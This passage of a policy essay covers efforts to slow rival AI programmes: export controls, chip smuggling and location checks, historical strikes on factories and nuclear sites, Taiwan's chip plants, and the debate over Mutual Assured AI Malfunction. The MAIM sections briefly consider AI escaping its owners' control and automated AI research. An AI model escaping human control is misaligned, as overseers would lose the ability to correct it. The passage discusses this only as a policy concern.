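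Congress may soon legislate on these controls. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on 3 December the last committee chairman whose consent was needed agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence bill. None is law yet, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. The AI Overwatch Act, which a House committee approved by 42 votes to 2 in January, would write the Blackwell ban into law and restrict remote access. Eastland says the ban would last at least 18 months, while Lau and colleagues describe it as permanent. The MATCH Act would tighten the limits on chipmaking tools. It would give American officials time to negotiate with allies, then require them to apply the limits abroad whether or not the allies agree. Foreign toolmakers would also need American permission to service restricted machines in China,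 a softer version of an earlier ban on servicing. The Netherlands has a good deal to lose, because the Dutch toolmaker ASML expects about 20 percent of its revenue this year to come from China.

### How much has leaked

Known smuggling cases are large, but they show only the minimum amount smuggled. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. At tens of thousands of dollars a chip, that case probably involved tens of thousands of chips, or a few percent of China's stock. *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* reports that Senator Mike Rounds's office refers to at least eight Chinese networks that each made deals worth more than $100 million.

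A recent study found numerical patterns in the published weights of leading Chinese models that suggest their developers trained them on banned Blackwell chips, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. Such patterns could show which chips a developer used, but not whether it smuggled them or rented them abroad. Renting chips abroad was often legal until November.

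Renting abroad was probably the larger channel. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November rule could cut Nvidia's data centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year (The Vanguard USA, *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China*, 2026). At the latest quarter's rate, Nvidia's licensed sales to China would have been only about $10 billion a year. The forecast is rough, and some of the loss would come from other customers in the five countries that now need licences. Even so, it suggests that banning chip shipments to China left data centres elsewhere to meet much of the demand.

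Chinese production fills only part of the gap, given Huawei's small share of world output and the long wait for servers with Chinese chips. Some of Huawei's earlier supply came from outside China, through other Chinese companies that ordered thousands of advanced wafers from TSMC on its behalf. The November rule makes it harder for chip designers in restricted countries to convince a foreign plant that their orders are permitted. A shortage of memory could limit Huawei as much as a shortage of logic chips, and CNAS wants tighter controls on high-bandwidth memory.

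### Whether the controls slowed Chinese AI

A developer with fewer chips can run fewer experiments and serve fewer users. CNAS describes American companies responding to the compute shortage by limiting customers' use, cutting research or training smaller models. Chinese developers face the same choices with far less compute. Moonshot AI, for example, suspended new subscriptions after the Kimi K3 launch. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the November rule "sets everyone back in China". Tencent has a reason to stress the harm because it would benefit from looser rules, but large companies are reluctant to tell investors that they are short of computing power.

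Supporters of the controls also argue that selling chips to China leaves fewer for American buyers. When H200 sales stalled in March 2026, Nvidia moved its capacity at TSMC from the H200 to Vera Rubin, a newer chip that American companies had already ordered. Nvidia said in November that its backlog was so long that the new rule would not reduce its total revenue. The argument is strong for now, but it would no longer hold if TSMC had enough spare capacity to make chips for China without reducing American supply.

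Critics of the controls argue mainly that they haven't worked. After four years of restrictions, Chinese open-weight models are only some months behind the best American ones. Phenomenal World presents the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, as a dilemma for supporters of the controls. Either the company lacked advanced American chips and didn't need them, or it had them and the ban had failed.

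DeepSeek trained a good model despite the controls, but preventing even one good model is a high standard to hold them to. It is unclear how many more models DeepSeek would have trained, or how many more people it would have served, with three times the chips. Distillation, meaning training on another model's outputs, may also let a developer with little compute stay close behind one with much more. A small gap between models is therefore weak evidence that chips don't matter.

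Critics have a stronger case when they say that the controls encouraged China to build its own industry. Huawei's spending on tools rose from almost nothing to $7.3 billion in the first two years. The American rules probably sped up this effort but did not start it, since China had sought self-sufficiency since about 2017, and Patel and colleagues expect subsidised Chinese toolmakers to take market share with or without controls. Relaxing the rules has not reversed the effect, as Beijing turned away most of the H200s that Washington offered. By 2026, China was no longer willing to cooperate with Huang's plan to keep it dependent on Nvidia.

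There is good evidence that export controls reduced China's computing power, but poor evidence that they delayed its best models by a known amount. Rental prices would help to settle the dispute. An hour on an H100 should cost clearly more in China than elsewhere if the controls restrict supply, and only slightly more if most of the chips get through anyway. These prices would need careful interpretation, because many new Chinese data centres stood partly idle in 2025, according to Phenomenal World. Yet a year later, Moonshot reportedly had to piece together its Blackwell capacity from more than one provider. China may have had plenty of weak or scattered chips but too few good ones in any one place.

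Researchers could also compare the compute used to train Chinese and American models released at the same time, because test scores alone can't distinguish a well-supplied developer from one that relies on distillation. The useful measure of Chinese chip production is finished AI chips per year, including their memory, because counts of logic dies overstate what SMIC and Huawei can deliver. The February 2027 deadline for foreign data centres could provide a fairly clean test of whether rented chips were important. If they were, Chinese models released from late 2027 should fall further behind in training compute, and probably in ability too. If nothing changes despite serious enforcement, supporters of the controls will need to explain why.

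### Proposals to check where chips are

CNAS warns that without some check on location, nobody can confirm that exported chips stay with approved buyers. The Chip Security Act, one of the three bills now attached to the defence bill, would require such a check. Under the text that a House committee passed in March 2026, the Commerce Department would have up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips sent abroad. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the options as inspections, written assurances from companies and location signals from the chip.

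A location signal can work by timing. A trusted server sends a message, the chip answers with a secret key that identifies it, and the server measures the delay. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so an answer within 10 milliseconds means that the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. Hong Kong is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip there could not answer a server in Singapore in less than 26 milliseconds. Slow networks can only make a chip look farther away than it is. To evade this check, a smuggler would have to extract the key or keep the chip offline, and a chip that stops answering would be a reason to inspect.

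The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the requirement "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet it. Nvidia did not respond to that account, but on 30 November it said it would require specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can report the location of processors for government audits. That makes it hard to defend the claim that the requirement is infeasible.

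The Chip Security Act is less strict than its name suggests. According to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과* (2026), it lets the Commerce Department choose among the mechanisms and does not force companies to build in tracking or remote shutdown. The commerce secretary could also waive parts of it to protect American competitiveness. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, criticises the option of "periodic" inspections because owners who know when inspectors are coming can move chips in or out beforehand. Random visits would fix this at little extra cost. A separate bill, the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, would pay whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the fines that result from their reports. The Senate passed it in May and sent it to the House.

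Tracking would make it harder to move chips into China, but it cannot show who is using a chip over the internet. BIS depends on data centre operators for that information, and the November rule requires them to find out who owns their customers.

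## Attacks on factories: past campaigns and Taiwan's chip plants

Unlike an export control, an attack on a chip plant cuts off every customer. No state has openly attacked a chip plant to slow a rival's AI, so the evidence comes from older attempts to keep a weapon from being made. Their results range from almost no effect to the near-collapse of an industry. How much the target had in stock, how quickly it could repair or replace the plant, and whether the attackers came back mattered more than the size of the first attack, which explains little of the difference.

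### Ball bearings and synthetic fuel

In 1943 American bombers attacked Germany's ball-bearing industry because arms production depended on it and plants around the town of Schweinfurt made about half its output. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey (1945), whose staff inspected German plants and records as the war ended, found that the first raid, on 17 August, cut Schweinfurt's September output to 35 percent of its earlier level. A second raid on 14 October also did severe damage, but the Americans lost 62 of 228 bombers and did not attack the town again for four months.

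During the pause, a new German official with priority access to labour and materials spread production over more sites, engineers redesigned equipment to take other kinds of bearings, and manufacturers drew on large stocks. The machine tools had also survived better than the buildings. By the autumn of 1944 output had returned to its old level, and the Survey found no evidence that the raids had any measurable effect on essential war production. Albert Speer, the German armaments minister, said after the war that continuous attacks would have brought arms production to a standstill within four months. Nobody can test that estimate, but the campaign against synthetic fuel makes it plausible.

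The fuel campaign began in May 1944, when the plants were producing 316,000 tons a month. By September, output had fallen to 17,000 tons. Germany put as many as 350,000 people to work on repairs, and Leuna, the largest plant, was partly running again about ten days after the first raid. But this time the bombers kept returning. They attacked Leuna 22 times and dropped 18,328 tons of bombs on it, one and a half times as much as on the entire ball-bearing industry. Leuna's output averaged 9 percent of capacity from the first raid to the end of the war.

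The targets also differed. German aircraft makers had split their production among many small sites, and although the Allies hit every known aircraft plant in and after February 1944, the German air force accepted more planes in March than in January. The fuel plants were too large and complex to break up in the same way. Armies also use up fuel, so Germany's stocks were nearly gone within six months. In early 1945 Germany massed 1,200 tanks against the Russians in Poland, but the tanks ran out of gasoline and were stranded.

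### Attacks on nuclear programmes

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-supplied research reactor near Baghdad, which Iraq never rebuilt. *Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011), which draws on new Iraqi sources, concludes that Iraq had no organised weapons programme before the raid, started a secret one afterwards, and was close to being able to build a bomb by 1991. According to the Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux*, Saddam Hussein committed ten times as many scientists and ten times as much money to the effort. This account is less favourable than the view many people held for years, that the raid was a model of how to stop a nuclear weapon early.

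The raid caused some delay by forcing Iraq to switch from plutonium to uranium enrichment, which was slower and harder. The secret programme was also very inefficient, and Iraq still had no bomb when the 1991 Gulf War interrupted the work. Nobody can know whether Iraq would have had one sooner without the raid, because that depends on what its disorganised earlier effort would have become. But the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium for weapons. Braut-Hegghammer's policy brief *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* (2011) describes it as a way for Iraq to gain experience before acquiring a better one. Israel therefore probably destroyed less weapons capacity than it thought, and gave Iraq a much stronger motive to build a bomb. The Independent's *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor* (2021) describes a secret assessment in which the US State Department's intelligence branch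 suspected this.

Osirak was fairly typical of attacks on nuclear facilities. Kreps and Fuhrmann (2011), in *Attacking the Atom*, examined 16 such attacks between 1942 and 2007. Peacetime attacks delayed the target's programme only modestly. Wartime attacks delayed it less, because the attackers often missed or did not know where the important sites were. The successful strikes came long before the target was close to a bomb, when international law gives an attacker the least support.

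A nuclear program is also harder to destroy when it has many sites. Fuhrmann points out in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* that Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 each had one main facility, so Israel had to destroy only one building in each case. Iran had at least six important sites when Fuhrmann wrote. Countries that have mastered the technology can rebuild faster after an attack.

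Sixteen cases are too few to support fine distinctions, and they are not a random sample. Governments tend to attack when they expect to succeed. India called off a strike on Pakistan's enrichment plant in the 1980s, and the United States decided against attacking China's nuclear programme in the 1960s and North Korea's in 1994. If those governments judged their chances correctly, the average result of the attacks that took place overstates how well force would work against a typical target.

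### Iran since Stuxnet

Sabotage has a similar record. Security researchers discovered the Stuxnet malware in 2010, and most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel. It damaged centrifuges at Natanz, then Iran's main enrichment plant, and public estimates put the loss at about 1,000 of some 9,000 machines. Iran replaced them within months, and its output of enriched uranium kept rising. The operation killed no one and started no war, but nobody followed it with attacks large enough to keep Natanz from recovering.

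The air strikes of June 2025 did far more physical damage. Israel and the United States destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating. The first US intelligence assessment put the delay at "a few months", according to MPR News' *Early intel assessment says Iran's nuclear program was only set back* (2025). Later estimates were somewhat higher. Slattery, Landay and Banco of Reuters reported in May 2026 that US agencies believed Iran could have built a bomb in three to six months before the strikes and would need nine months to a year after them, a delay of about half a year. A second war began on 28 February 2026, and the estimate had not changed after two months of fighting, in which American forces mostly attacked conventional targets.

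The delay is short because the attackers destroyed the plants but not the uranium stockpile. Before the strikes Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, enough for ten bombs if enriched further, and as far as anyone outside Iran knows, it still has them. The delay could be longer than the official estimate because Israel also killed leading Iranian nuclear scientists, whose practical skill is harder to replace than equipment.

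These estimates describe how long Iran would need if it hurried, which it does not seem to be doing. In October 2026, 16 months after the first strikes, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) said the agency had seen no repair work at any of the damaged sites, according to The Straits Times' *UN nuclear inspectors see no evidence Iran repaired US-bombed sites* (2026). The attacks may therefore have delayed Iran by much more than six months.

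Because of the strikes, inspectors also lost most of what they knew about Iran's nuclear program. Before June 2025, the IAEA inspected Iranian sites almost daily. By November 2026, it could not say where the enriched uranium was (The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*), and it did not know the exact location of a declared enrichment plant at Isfahan (The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*). The strikes have not made Iran easier to bargain with, either. US intelligence analysts concluded in July that further attacks were unlikely to soften its position, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran’s Negotiating Position* (2026).

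An AI developer's installed chips and model weights are its equivalent of Iran's uranium. An attack on a chip plant leaves both intact.

### How Taiwan's plants compare

Taiwan's chip plants would be much harder to repair than the factories at Schweinfurt, where the machine tools survived even though the buildings fell. The machines in a chip plant are delicate and need very clean air and steady power. Replacing lithography machines would be slow because ASML has a long queue of buyers. TSMC also could not disperse a damaged plant's production among sheds and tunnels, as the German aircraft makers did. Since a new plant takes years to build, one successful attack might keep production down for a long time, which the Allies achieved at Leuna only through repeated raids.

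Existing stocks of AI chips would reduce the effect of an attack on chip plants far more than fuel stocks helped the German army, because an AI chip runs for years while a tank burns its fuel in a day.

Taiwan's advanced chip plants have only a few substitutes. Samsung and Intel also make advanced chips, and TSMC has one plant in mass production in Arizona. Handel Jones, who runs the research firm International Business Strategies, estimates that the Arizona plant processes about 30,000 wafers a month, compared with 250,000 to 300,000 advanced wafers in Taiwan. That is 10 to 12 percent of TSMC's supply, according to 聯合新聞網's *紐時：輝達、蘋果仍仰賴台製晶片* (2026), a Taiwanese news site's summary of a New York Times report.

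The big AI chip designers needed only about 12 percent of the world's advanced logic dies in 2025. If the US government had given them priority at the Arizona plant, the plant could in principle have made most of the dies they needed that year. This comparison is rough because the two estimates may define "advanced" differently. Demand for AI chips has also grown since then, and Nvidia's newest design, Rubin, needs a 3-nanometre process that the plant doesn't have.

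Packaging is the bigger obstacle. TSMC does all of its advanced packaging in Asia, so dies made in Arizona must be shipped to Taiwan to be finished. If Taiwan's plants stopped, American companies would have dies they could not use. But packaging capacity can grow quickly, so a plausible result is that AI chip output would nearly stop, then recover sooner than phone and computer chip output if governments prioritized AI.

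More production is moving abroad, but slowly. On 4 December 2026 TSMC broke ground on its fifth Arizona plant, part of a $265 billion plan for 12 facilities there, according to The Korea Times' *Trump to break ground on TSMC's Arizona expansion in US chipmaking push* (2026). The second plant should begin mass production of 3-nanometre chips in the third quarter of 2027. By then TSMC expects to be making 1.6-nanometre chips in Taiwan, so Arizona will still be about two generations behind. The third plant should start receiving equipment in September 2027, according to Chen's *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (2026). In Japan, TSMC's first plant makes older chip types, and its 3-nanometre plant will not open until 2028.

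The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wants American plants to supply 40 percent and later 50 percent of the country's demand for cutting-edge chips, up from less than 2 percent (Mint's *‘No more wafers’*). Taiwan's economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, doubts that the United States will ever match Taiwan's capacity, citing plans for 16 chip plants and new packaging plants on the island (*TSMC Taiwan Capacity Unrivaled by US*, 2026). The United States could reach Lutnick's target while Taiwan still made most of the world's cutting-edge chips. For at least the next two years, a war over Taiwan would stop most advanced chip production.

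### The silicon shield and the Broken Nest proposal

Some Taiwanese and American strategists call this dependence a "silicon shield". In their view, the plants protect Taiwan because China would damage its own economy by stopping them, and because the United States and its allies have a strong reason to defend them. Taiwan's government seems to accept the second reason, since its rules require chipmakers to keep their overseas plants at least one generation behind those at home, partly so that other countries will continue to need the island.

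If China expected to capture Taiwan's chip plants in working order, they would be a reason to invade rather than a deterrent. *Broken Nest* (McKinney and Harris, 2021) argues that China's forces could probably take Taiwan even if the United States intervened, and that threatening a war between great powers was becoming less believable and too dangerous. It proposes that Taiwan instead threaten to destroy TSMC's plants if China invaded, perhaps with a mechanism that would act automatically once someone had confirmed the invasion. The United States would help evacuate the engineers and lead sanctions on chip exports to China. Taiwan could also announce plans to fire missiles at Chinese chip plants. As a precedent, the paper cites Sweden, which made a similar threat in the Second World War about the iron mines that Germany wanted.

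They combine the threat with reassurance. The United States would state clearly that it does not support formal independence for Taiwan, so that Beijing would not think waiting meant losing the island. They admit that no single punishment would be enough to deter an invasion, and that Taiwan would find the plan hard to accept.

Taiwanese officials have rejected the idea of destroying the plants. In 2022 Chen Ming-tong, then head of Taiwan's National Security Bureau, called it unnecessary because TSMC cannot make advanced chips without foreign equipment and components. The next year, after an American congressman mentioned the idea, the defence minister, Chiu Kuo-cheng, said the armed forces would not tolerate anyone blowing up the island's facilities. A reply in The National Interest's *Can America Prevent a Chinese Invasion of Taiwan?* adds that Taiwan's own missiles need advanced chips,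 so destroying the plants would weaken its defence. It recommends refusing to sell chips to China instead.

An automatic trigger would also need a clear definition of an invasion. China might begin with a blockade or seize a small island, and it isn't obvious whether either should count. The system could act too late to be useful, or so soon that it wrecked Taiwan's most valuable industry over a crisis that diplomats might have settled.

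Explosives are probably unnecessary. Bloomberg reported in May 2024 that ASML and TSMC could disable the EUV machines remotely if China invaded, and that ASML had told Dutch officials this. Even without a remote switch, the machines would not run for long without ASML's engineers and spare parts, so China already has good reason to believe that it could not capture a working TSMC. Unlike blowing up the plants, disabling the machines would leave open the possibility of restarting them after a settlement, which would give Taiwan something to bargain with.

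### Who would lose most

Bloomberg Economics estimated in 2024 that a war over Taiwan would cost Taiwan about 40 percent of its economic output in the first year, China about 17 percent and the United States about 7 percent. Those figures include the effects of lost trade and financial turmoil as well as the loss of chips.

For AI alone, the United States would probably lose more than China if Taiwan's plants stopped. The United States receives most of the world's AI compute, and most of the chips contain dies from Taiwan. China receives far less, but Huawei's domestic output equals more than half of China's share. China might keep around half of its supply of new AI chips if Huawei could still get enough memory, while the United States would lose nearly all of its supply until it could package chips elsewhere.

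This weakens an argument that was stronger in 2021, when McKinney and Harris could describe TSMC as China's most important chip supplier and cite an estimate that only 6 percent of the chips used in China came from Chinese production. China's electronics industry still needs TSMC's chips, but American export controls have cut Chinese AI companies off from much of what TSMC makes. The controls slow China's AI and also reduce what China would lose if the plants stopped.

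The plants probably deter an invasion a little, because a war that stopped them would hurt China's economy. But China's claim to Taiwan is much older than TSMC, and a government that decided to enforce it out of national pride might accept a severe recession. A strike or blockade meant to slow American AI is a different danger, because its purpose would be to stop the plants, which in an invasion would be a side effect. Still, only a very frightened government would start a war for that reason.

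Frightened governments have taken such risks before. *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2009) covers the cases between 1941 and 2000 in which states attacked another country's nuclear sites or seriously considered it. The prospect of retaliation or international condemnation did not reliably deter them. They were more likely to attack when they thought the other state might use nuclear weapons or become more aggressive. These findings may not apply to a case involving the United States, which has nuclear weapons, because the targets in the study did not yet have them. Fuhrmann also says that the prospect of severe military consequences helped dissuade the United States from bombing China and North Korea.

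Moving production to Arizona affects the risk of war in two opposite ways. It gives the United States less reason to defend Taiwan, which makes an invasion more attractive to China, but it also reduces the harm that wrecking Taiwan's plants would do to American AI. The Arizona plant makes only about a tenth of TSMC's supply, so neither effect has been large so far. The packaging plants planned there could limit the harm to American AI sooner than more wafer plants would, because American companies could then turn Arizona's dies into finished AI chips without sending them to Taiwan.

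## Threats to sabotage rival training projects

A state that could damage a rival's AI industry might get what it wants just by threatening to. The best-known plan for using such threats is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), set out in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) by Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They argue that rivals will sabotage any state's aggressive bid to dominate the world through AI, and that states expecting this will hold back.

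MAIM is a threat against production, so a state has to carry it out before the weights spread. Much of the disagreement about whether MAIM would prevent or start a war comes from that deadline.

### How MAIM is supposed to work

The argument starts with superintelligence, AI that is vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. If only one state controlled it, that state could invent weapons faster than anyone else and might find a way to disable its rivals' nuclear forces. Its rivals could not rely on its promise to behave well, and they would also be in danger if it lost control of the system. They therefore have a reason to stop the project whether or not its owner can control the AI. They also have the means, because frontier training takes place in large, hot buildings full of expensive hardware, and most developers have weak defences against foreign spies.

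The main target is what the proposal calls an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research without human help and each generation designs the next. This could turn a small lead into a large one. If research ran ten times as fast, a six-month lead would be worth five years of progress at the old pace. Rivals have much less reason to attack each other if progress is steady and they stay a few months apart.

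The plan to threaten sabotage does not cover every dangerous ability. In the interview *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025), Hendrycks says that a model with expert knowledge of viruses would mostly help terrorists. Great powers would have good reason to cooperate against this threat and little reason to sabotage each other over it.

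The attacks form an escalation ladder that runs from covert sabotage through open cyberattacks and physical attacks on AI facilities to wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Each step gives the rival a chance to back down and lets the attacker see whether a milder measure is enough. Hendrycks calls physical strikes "pretty needless" because he expects cyberattacks to be sufficient.

Several measures are meant to keep sabotage from escalating. Governments would tell each other which projects they would attack, and inspectors would check how large data centres are being used. Developers would build those data centres far from cities, so that an attack would harm fewer civilians. States would also avoid protecting their projects so heavily that a rival could not see or reach them.

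This last measure is the strangest, since it means a country must leave its most valuable industry open to attack. Hendrycks argues that American developers would need many years to keep out a superpower's spies and would lose their foreign researchers by doing so, and that China would be left guessing about what they were building. But the same strategy includes keeping powerful models away from terrorists. A developer would need enough security to stop a criminal gang from stealing its weights, but not enough to stop Chinese intelligence from watching. That may be possible today, but it gets harder as AI makes criminals better at hacking.

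### Telling dangerous data centres from ordinary ones

A state that followed this plan would have to distinguish threatening projects from data centres that merely run consumer services. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to develop ways of doing this, so that they don't attack the wrong sites. The two are hard to tell apart by their equipment, because the same chips can do either job. An intelligence recursion would also consist largely of running finished models, as a consumer service does.

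An outsider could look for indirect signs that a site is training AI rather than serving users. A consumer service exchanges a lot of data with the public and is busiest when its users are awake, while a research project mostly sends data between its own machines. Spies could find out who works at a site and on what. However, a developer can fill the quiet hours with training, or hide a secret project by running it beside a popular service.

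Even a good test for dangerous AI projects would raise many false alarms, because such projects are rare. Suppose a rival has 20 large data centres, one of which houses a dangerous project, and a test classifies any site correctly 95 percent of the time. On average it will flag 0.95 dangerous sites and 0.95 harmless ones (5 percent of 19), so half of its alarms will be false. The 95 percent figure is generous, since software has reached that accuracy only on the easier task of detecting AI training, and only with the operator's help.

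In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, the political scientist Arnold (2025) doubts that either the United States or China would make the distinction accurately and in time. Arnold imagines American officials who see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is racing ahead, when it is really preparing a national cloud service. Officials could also miss a real advance, because satellites cannot detect better algorithms. DeepSeek-R1 surprised senior American officials in January 2025 partly because its developer had needed much less hardware than they expected. DeepSeek did not overtake the American developers, so missing it was not a disaster, but officials could miss a more important advance in the same way.

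Inspections would help more than spying. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to MAIM's critics, mentions checks on where chips are and AI inspections of data centres. Arnold objects that the proposal relies on AI inspection tools that don't exist yet and might arrive too late.

Developers could also train models and serve customers in separate buildings, which would make the two easier to tell apart. That would be expensive during a chip shortage, when a company gets more out of its chips by switching them between the two uses.

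Plan A, a proposal from the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, would write the distinction between training and deployment into a US–Chinese agreement. According to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, developers would publish what happens in frontier training data centres, while data centres that serve customers would stay private. Anyone cheating would then have a strong reason to hide research in a data centre registered as serving customers, so inspectors would still need some way to check the private sites.

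### Whether sabotage would deter anyone

The name MAIM alludes to mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other could destroy it in return. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, list seven conditions that made that standoff stable and argue that AI clearly fails four of them and may fail the other three. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the comparison is loose, because nuclear deterrence threatens revenge after an attack, while MAIM threatens to disable a project before it succeeds. The last column of the table covers how far that reply helps.

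| Nuclear deterrence | AI projects | Does the reply help? |
|---|---|---|
| A launch is an unmistakable line | Progress is gradual | No |
| Defenders see missiles coming | A project may be hidden or misjudged | No |
| Defenders know who attacked | AI attacks are hard to trace | Partly |
| Weapons survive to strike back | Nobody knows what would survive | Yes, because MAIM needs no revenge |
| Retaliation almost surely works | Sabotage may fail | No |
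| Weapons don't launch themselves | AI may escape control | Partly, because this is another reason to intervene |
| Both sides understand the rules | Few officials have heard of them | No |

Attribution is rated "partly" because Hendrycks and Khoja give sabotage two purposes. They say it can deter even if nobody knows who did it, which is plausible because a developer that keeps losing work has less reason to continue. They also say early attacks can serve as a signal to a rival that it has crossed a line. That requires the rival to recognise the damage as deliberate and to know whose line it crossed.

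A more basic objection is that the threatened punishment is too small. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) point out in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary from the American research institute RAND, that a state which gives in to the threat loses its AI programme, which is about what it would lose if it carried on and was sabotaged, so it may as well try. If it values winning at 50 times what the project costs, it should go ahead unless it thinks sabotage has more than a 98 percent chance of success.

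David Abecassis makes a related argument in *Refining MAIM*, a Machine Intelligence Research Institute essay that speaks only for its author. Developers watch their training runs closely, so they would probably notice interference and restore an earlier saved version. Attacks on hardware are unlikely to reach all of it, just as Stuxnet reached only some of Iran's centrifuges. To frighten a determined state, an attacker would have to threaten things other than AI, which would make a general war more likely.

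Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful without stopping superintelligence altogether. A state that fears sabotage must spend money on protection that it could have spent on research. If rivals single out the riskiest methods, such as fully automated research, it may also choose safer ones. This is a good answer to the claim that MAIM would achieve nothing, but a much weaker defence of the original claim that no state would dare to try.

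Delay also does little to change who is ahead if both sides sabotage each other. If each loses two months of work in every six, both move at two thirds of their former speed, and a follower that was six months behind needs nine months to reach the leader's current position.

RAND's commentators also doubt that anyone would carry out the threat on a large scale. Mazarr notes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. An attacker might not need to hit them all, since in 2023 only about 140 data centres worldwide were of the class used for frontier training, and a single developer uses far fewer. But even a small attack could bring a severe response. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 American nuclear review left open nuclear retaliation for a sufficiently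 damaging cyberattack. In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, a later review of the debate, Delaney adds that the United States could not be sure that a long-range Chinese missile carried a conventional warhead. China's leaders might accept American dominance rather than risk a nuclear war over it.

RAND's commentary also calls MAIM "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja think instead that the state seeking total dominance is the aggressor and its rivals are defending themselves. They expect officials to come to agree as they understand the stakes, and point out that nuclear deterrence would have sounded absurd in 1930. Their argument is strongest against a government that openly seeks to dominate others, and is hard to apply to a private company that says it is building a better product and may well believe it.

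### Where to draw the line

A threat works best when the other side knows what would trigger it. Wildeford and Delaney worry about "salami slicing", in which a developer moves towards superintelligence in steps so small that none seems worth a war. In a comment on their article, a defender of MAIM proposed drawing the line at thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research. An outsider could still struggle to see when a company crosses that line, because the company might automate nine tenths of its research one year and most of the rest the next.

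Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a red line can deter even if it is vague. American generals have said they might respond with nuclear weapons to a devastating cyberattack on essential infrastructure. They haven't specified how severe it would have to be, and nobody has taken down the US power grid. But foreign governments have no ordinary reason to black out American cities, so they can easily stay far from that line, while AI developers' normal work brings them close to theirs. A vague threat against AI projects would therefore either deter much harmless work or, more likely, deter nobody until the first project was sabotaged.

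Abecassis thinks a red line at automated research would also come too late. Some people expect self-improving AI to reach superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for a government to notice, decide and act. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put it at months to years, which would give a rival time for several rounds of pressure. If it takes only days or weeks, the threat of sabotage would fail to prevent superintelligence, which is what it is meant to do.

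Under the proposal, states can use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. Abecassis calls this circular, because a state needs inspections to know when to make the threat. Hendrycks and Khoja expect the process to begin with ordinary spying and improve from there. That would remove the circularity, but states would then make their first and most dangerous decisions with the worst information.

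Abecassis would move the red line to advanced chip plants or to the gathering of large amounts of compute in data centres. Both are much easier for outsiders to see and come years before the danger. But governments would then be holding back useful AI along with dangerous AI, and they would find it hard to justify attacking a half-built data centre that might later be used for advertising.

### The incentive to strike early

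A threat against production loses most of its force once the developer has finished the model and copied the weights, because an attack could then only slow the next model and reduce how many copies the developer could run. MAIM's defenders favour drawing the line at AI systems that are doing research. That line is already partly beyond this point, because these systems are finished models and their owner may already have copied them.

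The evidence improves over time, while the chance of stopping the project falls. A simple calculation shows how this favours early attacks. Let *p* be the chance that the project is really dangerous and *q* the chance that an attack would stop it. Let *L* be the harm that the project would do if it were dangerous, and *C* the harm that the attack would bring on the attacker, including retaliation. An attack then looks worthwhile if

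*p* × *q* × *L* > *C*

Suppose a government thinks *L* is 20 times *C*, a modest ratio for something it considers a threat to its survival. If an attack today has an 80 percent chance of success, the government should attack once it thinks the project has more than a 6 percent chance of being dangerous. At that threshold, about 15 out of 16 attacks would hit a project that posed no such danger. If the government waits until an attack has only a 5 percent chance of success, the expected benefit of attacking only equals *C*, even when the danger is certain.

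A careful government would also consider the value of waiting for better evidence while an attack could still succeed, but it can wait only if it trusts its intelligence services to warn it in time. Starting with the mildest step on the escalation ladder doesn't remove the incentive to attack early either. Mild sabotage is less risky, so a government would need even less evidence to justify it. This should make a first attack more likely, though less dangerous.

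Arnold describes a spiral in which each side expects to be attacked as it nears superintelligence, and so considers attacking first. Mazarr observes that whoever reaches superintelligence before the attack comes can probably prevent it, which gives developers a reason to work quickly and in secret. Rehman and colleagues call the likely result a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

Hendrycks and Khoja accept most of these dangers but blame them on the race to superintelligence, which they say would tempt frightened states to attack even if no one had proposed MAIM. They argue that talks, inspections and limited first steps would at least make the attacks less likely and less destructive. They are right that a government can panic without a doctrine. But a doctrine leads armed forces to prepare the tools for sabotage and officials to see using them as normal, so it could worsen a crisis even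 if every measure it recommends is sensible.

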